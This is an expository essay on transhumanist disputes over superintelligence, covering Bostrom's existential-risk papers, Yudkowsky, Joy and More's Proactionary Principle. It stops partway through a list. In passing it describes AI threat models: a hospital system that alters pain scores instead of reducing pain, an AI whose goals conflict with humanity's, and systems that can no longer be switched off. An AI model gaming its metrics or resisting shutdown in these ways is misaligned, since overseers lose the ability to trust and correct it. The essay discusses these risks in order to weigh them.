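# Superintelligent AI as opportunity or threat: the transhumanist critique of existential-risk thinking

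## The question and its terms

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Since the 1990s transhumanists have argued over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Some treat it above all as an existential risk, a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Others, including the philosopher Max More, object that people who think this way focus on the worst outcome and neglect the potential benefits, above all an end to ageing. The usual reply, often from fellow transhumanists, is that humanity can reach those benefits only if it first avoids mistakes from which it could not recover.

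In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a sufficiently capable AI would develop goals that conflict with humanity's, and that humanity would lose the conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people a day, and on present trends they will kill everyone now alive.

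Both statements could be true at once, and both concern the deaths of the same eight billion people. In the first case, everyone dies more or less together and no one comes after them, while in the second, people die one at a time over most of a century and their children and grandchildren take their places. A large part of the dispute is about how much this difference matters, and stating the dispute properly requires some vocabulary.

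### Human-level AI, superintelligence and alignment

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. A system that could answer a law firm's letters, repair its payroll software and plan a drug trial, each about as well as a competent professional, would qualify, but a program that only plays chess would not, however well it plays. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe something similar in economic terms, as cheap, generally intelligent machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research. The boundary is vague, and Bostrom chooses not to fix it in his 2026 paper because, he says, his argument does not depend on where it falls.

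Superintelligence is a higher bar. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, a reference text of the World Transhumanist Association, requires that it radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field, social skills and general wisdom included. Such a system would see further than the leading oncologists about cancer and further than the leading diplomats about a ceasefire. He distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Weak superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster: at a thousand times the speed, it gets through a thousand times as much thinking in a day. Strong superintelligence is also better in kind, as a human mind is better than a dog's, and no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would close that gap. (He adds that the line may blur, since a patient enough human with enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything a computer can.)

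Writers often discuss human-level AI and superintelligence together because machines that can do scientific research can do research on AI. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that early systems would quickly build more advanced ones, a feedback process called an "intelligence explosion". If that is right, a decision to build human-level AI may turn out to be a decision to build superintelligence as well.

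Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. If designers want a hospital system to reduce patients' pain, but it learns to alter the pain scores in the records instead, it is misaligned. Designers and humanity may also want different things. In the *FAQ*, Bostrom says that a superintelligence that faithfully serves one person or company could also be an existential catastrophe if it permanently shuts almost everyone else out of the benefits.

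### Transhumanism and existential risk

The *FAQ* formally defines transhumanism as both a movement and a field of study. Members of the movement hold that people can and should use reason to fundamentally change the human condition, above all with widely available technologies that end ageing and strengthen minds and bodies. The field of study covers the promises and dangers of these technologies and the ethics of using them. For example, a typical aim of the movement would be a therapy that kept a seventy-year-old's body in the condition of a twenty-five-year-old's, and the field of study would include research on who gets the therapy and what could go wrong with it.

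Existential risk includes more than the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as anything that could prematurely end intelligent life from Earth, or drastically and permanently ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. This would include a world government that permanently blocked all further technological change, even if it never killed anybody, but not a nuclear war that killed most people if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

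The word "premature" also matters. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity is bound to die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down. An extinction that came as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. Bostrom also takes "humanity" to include any intelligent life that descends from humans, so people who changed themselves until they were no longer *Homo sapiens* might have lost nothing.

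He sorts existential catastrophes into four classes:

- extinction before humanity reaches technological maturity, that is, something close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets there;
- flawed realization, in which it gets there in a dismal and irreparable way;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later loses them.

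Permanent stagnation complicates the contrast between risk and opportunity. On this definition, never developing the most powerful technologies is an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom allows that permanently closing off any transformation of human biology might be one too. If nothing else led to technological maturity, a permanent ban on superintelligence could therefore count as one by the standard its supporters use to justify it. Even a long delay would not by itself count.

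### Whose lives count, and what waiting costs

An evaluation is person-affecting if it counts only the interests of people who already exist or who will exist regardless of the choice being evaluated. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child have not wronged the child, because the child never exists. An impersonal evaluation also counts people whose existence depends on the choice, so the happy life the child would have had is a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to have the child.

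The difference is small for a single family but enormous for extinction. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that illustrates this. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the second also destroys a future that might last another billion years. On a strictly person-affecting view, that lost future doesn't count, so the second war is worse by roughly the deaths of the remaining one percent.

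In practice, a person-affecting view covers mostly people alive today and few members of future generations, even though somebody will be born in any case. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observes that any decision large enough to affect the future also changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so different choices lead to different sets of people.

The opportunity cost of a choice is what one gives up by making it, and here the choice is usually to wait. If a treatment for ageing arrives in 2050 when it could have arrived in 2040, the opportunity cost of the delay is the lives of the people who die of old age in between. On an impersonal view, it also includes the good lives that people would have lived if a larger and richer civilisation had started sooner. Both views count delay as a loss, but they differ on whether greater safety justifies it.

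### Four disagreements in one

Anyone who calls superintelligence an opportunity or a threat takes a position on at least four matters, and it helps to separate them.

One question, a factual one, is how likely each outcome is. Most of the attention goes to the catastrophe probability, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, which people in the field often call "P(doom)". Other probabilities matter as much, such as the chance that superintelligence would end ageing and the chance that ordinary medicine would do so without it. None of these is a frequency that anyone could look up. Bostrom treats probability here as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. In his example, a cave is unsafe for you to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if the cave is empty.

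People who agree on the odds may still weigh the gains and losses differently. They may disagree about whether to take a person-affecting or an impersonal view, and about how much speed matters. Bostrom and colleagues separate the aim that Earth-originating life should eventually realise its potential from the aim that this should happen soon enough for people now alive to share in it. Measuring an AI system will not settle how much weight each aim deserves, because that depends, they say, on the values of whoever is judging.

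Decisions also have to be made before the evidence is complete, so the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Precautionary principles justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Under More's Proactionary Principle of 2004, people are free to innovate by default, and those who would restrict that freedom must make their case. When nobody has built a technology yet, neither side can prove much, so the side that bears the burden is likely to lose.

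Finally, people disagree about what deserves attention and money, which is a separate question from what is likely. In the *FAQ*, Bostrom thinks a programme to detect asteroids large enough to end civilisation is probably worth paying for because it is cheap, even though such an impact is very unlikely. Conversely, spending on a likely disaster would be a poor use of money if no amount could avert it. The complaint that existential-risk thinking crowds out hope is mainly about priorities, since one can make it without disputing any estimate of probability.

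### The same odds and two verdicts

Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on all the facts. They both think that if a laboratory launches superintelligence today, there is a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone and a 90 percent chance that it ends ageing and nearly all other causes of death. If the laboratory first spends ten years working on alignment, they think the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 percent.

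Ruth counts only people now alive, and counts each death equally. Launching today would cause 800 million expected deaths, a tenth of eight billion. If she waits a decade, roughly 620 million people will die in the meantime, at 170,000 a day, and launching then would cause expected deaths of 5 percent of the survivors, or about 370 million more. The total for waiting is 990 million, so she would launch today. By the same calculation, she would wait if she expected ten years of work to bring the risk below about 2.4 percent.

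Daniel counts everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian of this kind, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On this estimate, Daniel should readily accept a ten-year delay to reduce the risk by five points.

They also disagree about what a government may do. Ruth holds that officials who want to stop the laboratory must first show that stopping it would save more lives than it would lose. Daniel holds that the laboratory must show its system is safe before it puts other people's lives at risk. This disagreement does not follow from their calculations, since someone who accepted all of Ruth's arithmetic might still side with Daniel, for instance because the 10 percent figure came from the laboratory itself.

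If a donor gave them a hundred million dollars, Ruth would spend it on ageing research and on working out what a good future with advanced AI could look like, which she thinks too few people are doing. Daniel would spend it on alignment. They could argue about this for years without either learning anything new about the probability of catastrophe.

### Precaution among transhumanists

Some people want AI development to stop permanently, but the most prominent advocates of a halt do not, so the dispute is not simply between supporters and opponents of technology. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from an online companion to their book, that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as fast as possible before he concluded that alignment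 would not happen automatically. Both reject the idea that the only choices are to build superintelligence now or never. They want a global ban, and Bostrom notes that the treaty they propose has no end date, though he too reads them as wanting superintelligence after some very long delay.

Bostrom is hard to place on either side. He did more than almost anyone to make existential risk a subject of study, yet in his 2026 paper he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. The two positions are compatible, since he adopts the person-affecting view in that paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He also warns that his results do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

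The movement's official texts have long included both concerns. The *FAQ* calls work to prevent disasters an essential part of the transhumanist agenda. More and Bostrom both helped draft *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). The version that the board of Humanity+ adopted in 2009 calls for both the reduction of existential risks and the preservation of life and health to be "heavily funded". It does not say which should come first when there is not enough money for both.

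## 1988–2003: Transhumanists divide over superintelligence

### The Extropians

In 1988 Max More and his colleagues started *Extropy*, a magazine about using technology to overcome the limits of human life. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The magazine grew into the Extropy Institute. The people around it called themselves Extropians, met at conferences and argued at length on an email list. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote on the list in the 1990s, before it was clear that they disagreed about anything important.

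Extropians had two different things in mind when they talked about machines more intelligent than people. One was artificial intelligence, a designed mind that may have little in common with a human one. The other was a merger of people with their machines. Its most complete form would be uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, where it could run faster and think better. In 1994 *Extropy* published an article by Hanson about what would follow if uploads came first.

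More hoped that people would merge with machines. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he wrote that designed AI seemed to get further away with every step forward. He found it more plausible that people would gradually add computing to their bodies and organisations until they were superhumanly intelligent themselves. He also argued that moving quickly would be safer, because the faster and more continuously people absorb each advance, the less likely they are to lose control of the technology.

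If people themselves become superintelligent, they have little reason to ask whether superintelligence will be kind to them. The question is urgent only if a designed mind becomes superintelligent first, and quickly. Max More granted that this could happen and that transhumanists had to keep working on the danger of an unfriendly AI, but he did not think this scenario was likely.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

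Yudkowsky, who expected superintelligence to be a designed mind, wrote essays as a teenager in the late 1990s urging people to build it as soon as possible. He argued that if moral values are real, a superintelligence would probably discover them, because it would be so much better than people at finding things out. If they are not real, he reasoned, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than this one. He concluded that building it would lose nothing and might gain a great deal.

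Both branches have a gap. A mind could work out what is right without wanting to do it, much as a biologist can learn what a shark wants without wanting it. People can reasonably object to being killed even if no moral law exists independently of what they care about.

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that an AI would behave well. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* attempts to specify the design features that would make an AI benevolent, or "Friendly", and covers how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's. If benevolence has to be specified, an AI built without that specification may well not be benevolent.

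The full change came late the following year. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls reviewing his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done. He compares himself to someone about to step on ground that might hide a landmine. He had clever arguments for taking the step, and he would have been saved only by refusing to move until he knew the ground was safe. He later told readers to treat anything he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name.

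Yudkowsky changed his position after reconsidering his own designs, not in response to an experiment or accident. Readers who had never trusted those designs learned little from his admission about anyone else's. But he had moved the burden of proof, since by 2003 he needed a reason to go ahead, whereas in 1997 he would have needed a reason to wait.

### Joy's call to relinquish, and two replies

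The general public first encountered the subject through an outsider, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 1998, Joy ran into the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book in which people gained near immortality by merging with robots, and Joy felt sure it understated the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) called on humanity to give up the most dangerous research in genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines.

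He worried most that the products of all three fields could copy themselves, so that one robot or engineered microbe could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large, closely guarded programmes, but a small group or even one person might be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. And the companies developing them for profit had no incentive to publicise the dangers.

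Joy thought that computers would be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. When a land bridge joined the two Americas, slightly more efficient mammals from the north displaced almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space. Joy, who had spent decades trying to make software reliable, added that in his experience people overestimate their ability to design things.

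Joy rejected emigration into space as a way out because it would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the rest. He also rejected defensive shields. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a sort of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy pointed out that an immune system can attack the body it protects. That left what he called relinquishment, limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

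Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 treaty banned them. The precedent is weaker than he claimed, because countries that gave up those weapons could continue other biological research, whereas Joy knowingly proposed limits on research that might also cure most diseases. He thought people should not pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. He also expected verification to be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons, because the civilian and military uses of the new technologies are hard to separate. Inspectors would need access to companies' private research, and scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations.

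Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. Boing Boing's *Kurzweil and Joy on the 21st century* (2003) quotes him as saying that relinquishment was useless as a strategy because the technologies were advancing on hundreds of fronts, and that the only option left was to prepare defences.

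He did accept relinquishment at the right level, as Foresight Institute's *fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology* records. Under this fine-grained approach, developers would give up particular dangerous designs but continue working in the field. For instance, they might avoid nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild and build ones that need a rare ingredient to work, as Drexler had recommended.

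Joy and Kurzweil broadly agreed on the odds. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and said that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy reasonably quoted the figure as cause for alarm, since a chance only a little better than even leaves nearly as large a chance of disaster. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone could stop the technologies and whether defences would work.

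More answered Joy in May 2000, a few weeks after the essay came out, and went further than Kurzweil. He agreed that a worldwide ban was unworkable. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect, and six billion people would not forgo technologies that promised wealth, health and military power. A partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technologies to everyone else. He admitted that reckless developers would also ignore fine-grained limits. He argued that open societies should develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defences.

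He also thought the ban was wrong in itself. Joy's reasoning reminded him of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little and might earn an infinite reward. Relinquishment looks like a good bet only if it sacrifices little and is likely to work, and More denied both. Billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the technologies might cure. He said that he too worried about human extinction, and that he saw it happening every day as people aged and died one at a time, which he called "serial extinction".

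He also argued that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it would not follow that it was right, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above mere survival. No estimate of risk could refute this argument. Four years later he turned his objections into a general rule, the Proactionary Principle.

More's plan to race ahead and build defences makes most sense when the danger comes from somebody else. It offers much less protection if a responsible laboratory in an open society builds the first superintelligence and makes a mistake.

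### *Existential Risks* (2002)

Bostrom discussed that possibility in a paper he first presented in April 2001 to associates of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Bostrom talked to Joy, among others, while writing it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect (scope) and how badly (intensity). For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, where "terminal" covers permanently ruined prospects as well as extinction.

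He divided these risks into four classes, which he reworked in 2013. A "posthuman" society here is one whose members are much more capable and live much longer than people today.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device |
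| Crunch | Humanity survives but never becomes posthuman | A world government permanently stops technological progress |
| Shriek | A posthuman world arises, but it realises very little of what is possible and desirable | A few people choose the goals of the first superintelligence and impose their own values |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on play and other unproductive pursuits |

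Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as a crunch, so he wrote that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding every existential disaster. But he thought a crunch much less likely than a bang, and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking unless technological and economic progress slowed substantially. Much of the later quarrel is about that ranking, because someone who expected regulators to block progress would rank a crunch higher.

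Bostrom's discussion of shrieks comes surprisingly close to More's position. Many people alive today would like to become posthuman, he writes, and one might hold that a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible. On this view, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now alive would miss it unless there were a breakthrough in life extension or many of the dead were frozen for later revival. In a footnote, he adds that the 150,000 deaths each day would already be part of a potentially existential disaster. He leaves open whether the view is correct.

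Critics outside the movement objected to the definition of existential risk. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, it sets the bar needlessly high and puts historic violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable. But he meant the category of existential risk to guide priorities, and a reader who sets priorities by the definition alone will rank recoverable horrors lower.

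#### Why trial and error fails

People have mostly learned to handle danger through trial and error. After a plane crash, for example, investigators study the wreckage, and later aircraft are safer. This works only if somebody survives the mistake and gets another chance to apply the lesson, which an existential catastrophe rules out by definition. A civilisation that waits to see what happens, limits the damage and learns from it could therefore handle every other danger well and still be unprepared for an existential one.

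Bostrom gave further reasons to expect people to manage such risks badly. Nobody has witnessed an existential catastrophe, so people's fear of one is probably out of proportion to the threat. Their institutions and habits developed in response to disasters that left survivors. And protection from extinction benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it, so markets will probably supply too little.

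He concluded that humanity needed a "proactive" approach, which meant anticipating new kinds of threat, acting decisively to prevent them and bearing the moral and economic costs. The term is confusingly similar to "proactionary", which More later chose for his own principle.

Even if this argument is right, it may not apply equally to every technology, because some catastrophes have smaller versions that people can learn from. Bostrom noted that small meteors help astronomers estimate the danger from large ones, but he thought that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. How far the argument applies to superintelligence depends largely on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones. If they do, developers can make and correct their mistakes on weak systems before they build strong ones, but they can't do this if the worst failures appear only in systems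 that people can no longer switch off.

Applied consistently, the argument is a reason for caution about anything irreversible, including a world authority with the power to stop research permanently, because nobody could learn from that mistake either. Bostrom did not dwell on this implication. The objection does not apply to a temporary halt as long as someone can still end it.

#### What Bostrom wanted done

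In Bostrom's example, a laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom, dangerous replicators are much easier to make than defences against them, and other laboratories are close behind. If a country refused to regulate the technology and all persuasion failed, he thought other states might have to use force against it, even though it had attacked nobody. Max More had warned Joy that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Bostrom accepted some coercion in an extreme case because he expected the alternative to be human extinction.

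But he did not favor precaution for its own sake. He thought the sound core of the precautionary principle was that people must act on the risks as they appear on present evidence. He thought stronger versions, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof when someone introduces a risky procedure, could easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

Bostrom also did not share Joy's faith in relinquishment. He wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating machines could be fatal. But people can influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He called this differential technological development. For example, vaccines should come before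 engineered viruses.

Superintelligence was among the technologies he wanted developed early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnology was available to attackers but not yet to defenders. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, except perhaps by making uploading easier. But even an unavoidable danger may be smaller if humanity faces it later, since years of work on alignment could make a later superintelligence safer than an earlier one.

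Bostrom put the overall probability of an existential disaster at no less than 25 percent and thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and added that even a 1 percent probability would deserve serious attention, given how much was at stake. For people who wanted to act for humanity as a whole, he proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

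Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so extinction is the worst case of every action. As Bostrom observed, people following maximin should therefore do whatever would be most enjoyable if the end were near. Maxipok is based on probabilities, so it still gives people a reason to reduce the risk.

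Maxipok takes no account of how soon an okay outcome arrives or whether it is splendid or merely tolerable. Suppose one policy offers a 90 percent chance of an okay outcome in 2100 and another offers an 89 percent chance of one in 2040. Under Maxipok, the first is better, however many people die in the intervening sixty years, unless the delay is itself a disaster of the kind Bostrom described under shrieks. Bostrom presented the rule as a way of getting priorities straight and acknowledged that there were other moral aims, but he had not yet shown that ignoring delay was reasonable.

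### *Astronomical Waste* (2003)

Bostrom's next paper on the subject starts from a premise that More could have endorsed: delay causes an enormous loss. An advanced civilisation could use the energy that stars now radiate into empty space to support people living good lives, and nobody can recover that energy once it has dissipated.

To estimate the loss, Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumes that it contains about 10¹³ stars. He uses earlier estimates that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. This gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around an average star.

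| | Minds running on computers | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People in the supercluster at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The third row repeats the second because the calculation treats a life as lasting about a century. The last row divides that figure by the roughly 3.2 billion seconds in a century. For computer minds, this gives about 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom gives as roughly 10²⁹. Even on the cautious estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with each second of delay.

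The estimate also rests on the moral assumptions that the lives would be worth living, that a good life matters just as much if many others exist, and that it matters just as much if it comes later. Bostrom argues that the last two assumptions can be relaxed somewhat and that one need not be a utilitarian to find the loss enormous.

#### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though all this seems to favour the greatest possible haste. His reason is that a civilisation that destroys itself loses every later century as well. He estimates that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He does not show his calculation, but a simple version gives the same result.

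Let *T* be the number of years for which people could inhabit the supercluster, and let *p* be the probability that they ever get there. Assume that each year of habitation is worth the same. Waiting *d* years shortens the period to *T* − *d*. If the wait also raises the probability by Δ*p*, it is worthwhile whenever

(*p* + Δ*p*)(*T* − *d*) > *pT*, that is, whenever *d* < *T* × Δ*p* / (*p* + Δ*p*).

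If *T* is one billion years and Δ*p* is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is at least ten million years, because the probability after the wait cannot exceed 1. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the limit is even longer. By the same formula, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

The number of lives per year multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the result is the same whether a second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives or 10¹³. The result holds because the future is very long and any delay that people could realistically cause is short. Later writers have mostly used Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss of the whole future, although he introduced it for the loss from delay.

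The conclusion depends heavily on not discounting later lives. If each year counts for 1 percent less than the one before, distant centuries hardly matter, and reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only one or two years of delay. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject discounting in ethics. Many governments discount future costs and benefits when appraising public projects, so a finance ministry using its usual methods might well favor speed.

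The formula also assumes that waiting carries no risk of its own. If humanity might destroy itself in some other way during the delay, part of the gain disappears. That is how Bostrom could favor early superintelligence in 2002 and put safety first in 2003. He valued its early arrival largely as a way to reduce other dangers.

#### People who are already alive

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom considers a utilitarian who takes the person-affecting view and so does not count the trillions of people who might be born.

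If nobody now alive will live long enough to share in the settlement of space, extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives. Bostrom calls that a large disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else, so where a person should put their efforts would depend on what they were best placed to do.

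Bostrom doubts that one can rule out living long enough. Medicine might learn to halt and reverse ageing, or superintelligence might arrive within a normal lifetime. He argues that technological forecasts have such a poor record that putting the chance below about 1 percent would be overconfident. Even a 1 percent chance of an astronomically large benefit may be worth an astronomical amount.

It is less clear that a single person would benefit that much. Bill Gates does not seem vastly happier than people with far less money, which suggests that extra resources soon stop making people happier. Bostrom answers that future technology might turn resources into well-being in new ways, by enlarging people's minds and extending their lives indefinitely. If the value of this does not level off, even a small chance of it dominates the calculation. Many people will hesitate to accept this argument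 because it lets a remote possibility outweigh nearly everything they can be sure of.

Anyone who counts only the people now alive has two aims that can conflict. Humanity must avoid destroying itself, and the technology must arrive before those people die. Bostrom's 2002 figure for the death rate implies that about 0.9 percent of them die each year. If everyone who lives to see the technology benefits equally, and success is otherwise nearly certain, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about thirteen months. For someone who counts every possible future life, the same reduction justifies a delay of ten million years.

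Bostrom did not do this second calculation in 2003. He concluded only that such a person should emphasise speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He did not publish a full model of where that balance lies until 2026.

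## 2004: The Proactionary Principle

More's general rule grew out of a dispute about medicine. In October 2003 President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics released *Beyond Therapy*, which was wary of using biotechnology to enhance healthy people. The Extropy Institute (2004) called the report "ultraconservative" and responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate held from 15 to 29 February 2004. The speakers included Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. The day before the summit opened, the institute promised a "ProActionary Statement" in its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004). The statement would oppose both the report and the precautionary principle, which the institute saw as a rallying point for opponents of biotechnology.

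More then wrote the principle, and the longevity website Fight Aging! quoted it that May in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004). Version 1.0 of More's own *The Proactionary Principle* never mentions artificial intelligence. Its examples are mostly chemicals, pesticides and genetically modified crops. More did not apply the principle to AI at any length until 2023, by which time the sociologist Steve Fuller had built a wider political programme on it.

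### The rule More wanted to replace

Asbestos shows why people wanted a precautionary principle. Regulators disregarded the danger while they lacked proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had proof it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. German environmental policy adopted a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that at least fourteen international documents contained some version of the idea.

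Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a mild version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It does not require action against every possible threat, and it does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

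The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* goes further. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed on it at a conference in Wisconsin in January 1998, though More dates it to 1999. They called for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if science had not fully established cause and effect, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity. More also quotes an even stricter wording without giving a source.

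| | Rio | Wingspread | Strictest wording More quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Any harm to health or the environment |
| What should happen | Governments do not use uncertainty to postpone measures | People take precautionary measures | Nobody may introduce the technology |
| Must the measures be cost-effective? | Yes | Not stated | No |
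| Who must prove the case | Not stated | The proponent of the activity | The proponent, who must prove that no harm will result |

More distinguishes weak versions of the precautionary principle, which cover only serious or irreversible harm, from strong ones. He adds that versions also differ over cost-effectiveness and how much evidence of harm they require. If "any possibility" of harm is enough, almost any restriction is easy to justify.

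More's quotation of the Wingspread text omits its last two sentences, which call for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected, and for an examination of every alternative, "including no action". A regulator who followed them would have to consider at least some of what More accuses the precautionary principle's supporters of ignoring.

### Six objections

Four of More's six objections concern what people overlook when they apply the precautionary principle. They imagine the worst that a new technology could do and assume that going without it will cause no disaster. They divert money and attention from infection and hunger, which are certain dangers, to speculative ones. They treat regulation as harmless, but richer countries have healthier populations, so a rule that slows the economy will tend to damage health. And they ignore the benefits of technology because they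 trust nature too much. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who showed that nearly all the dangerous chemicals people encounter are natural rather than synthetic.

These objections are strong against the strictest wording of the precautionary principle, under which a technology's benefits could never justify even a small harm. They are weaker against the Rio version, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires considering its costs. Max More nevertheless concluded that all versions were inadequate.

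More's fifth objection is that the precautionary principle illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. He argues that its supporters present themselves as responsible and innovators as reckless, which lets them impose their values without producing evidence. But More's own principle puts the burden on those who favor precaution, so he needs a reason for giving innovators the benefit of the doubt. He points out that strict precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. These examples are good evidence about technologies whose side effects people could survive and correct, but much weaker evidence about a technology that might kill everyone.

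More prefers the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares the precautionary principle to a preliminary injunction that an activist obtains without going to court or answering for the damage it does. Liability works well for a leaking chemical plant because the owner can pay the neighbours, but a company that caused human extinction would have nobody left to compensate.

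### The seven factors and their revisions

Version 1.0 asks decision makers to take account of seven factors, which in shortened form are:

1. The freedom to innovate is valuable, so those who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof.
2. People should judge risks by the available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases.
3. Known and proven threats to health and the environment take precedence over hypothetical ones.
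4. Technological risks deserve the same treatment as natural risks, and the benefits of technology count in full.
5. An assessment should include the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, the costs and risks of substitutes, and indirect effects.
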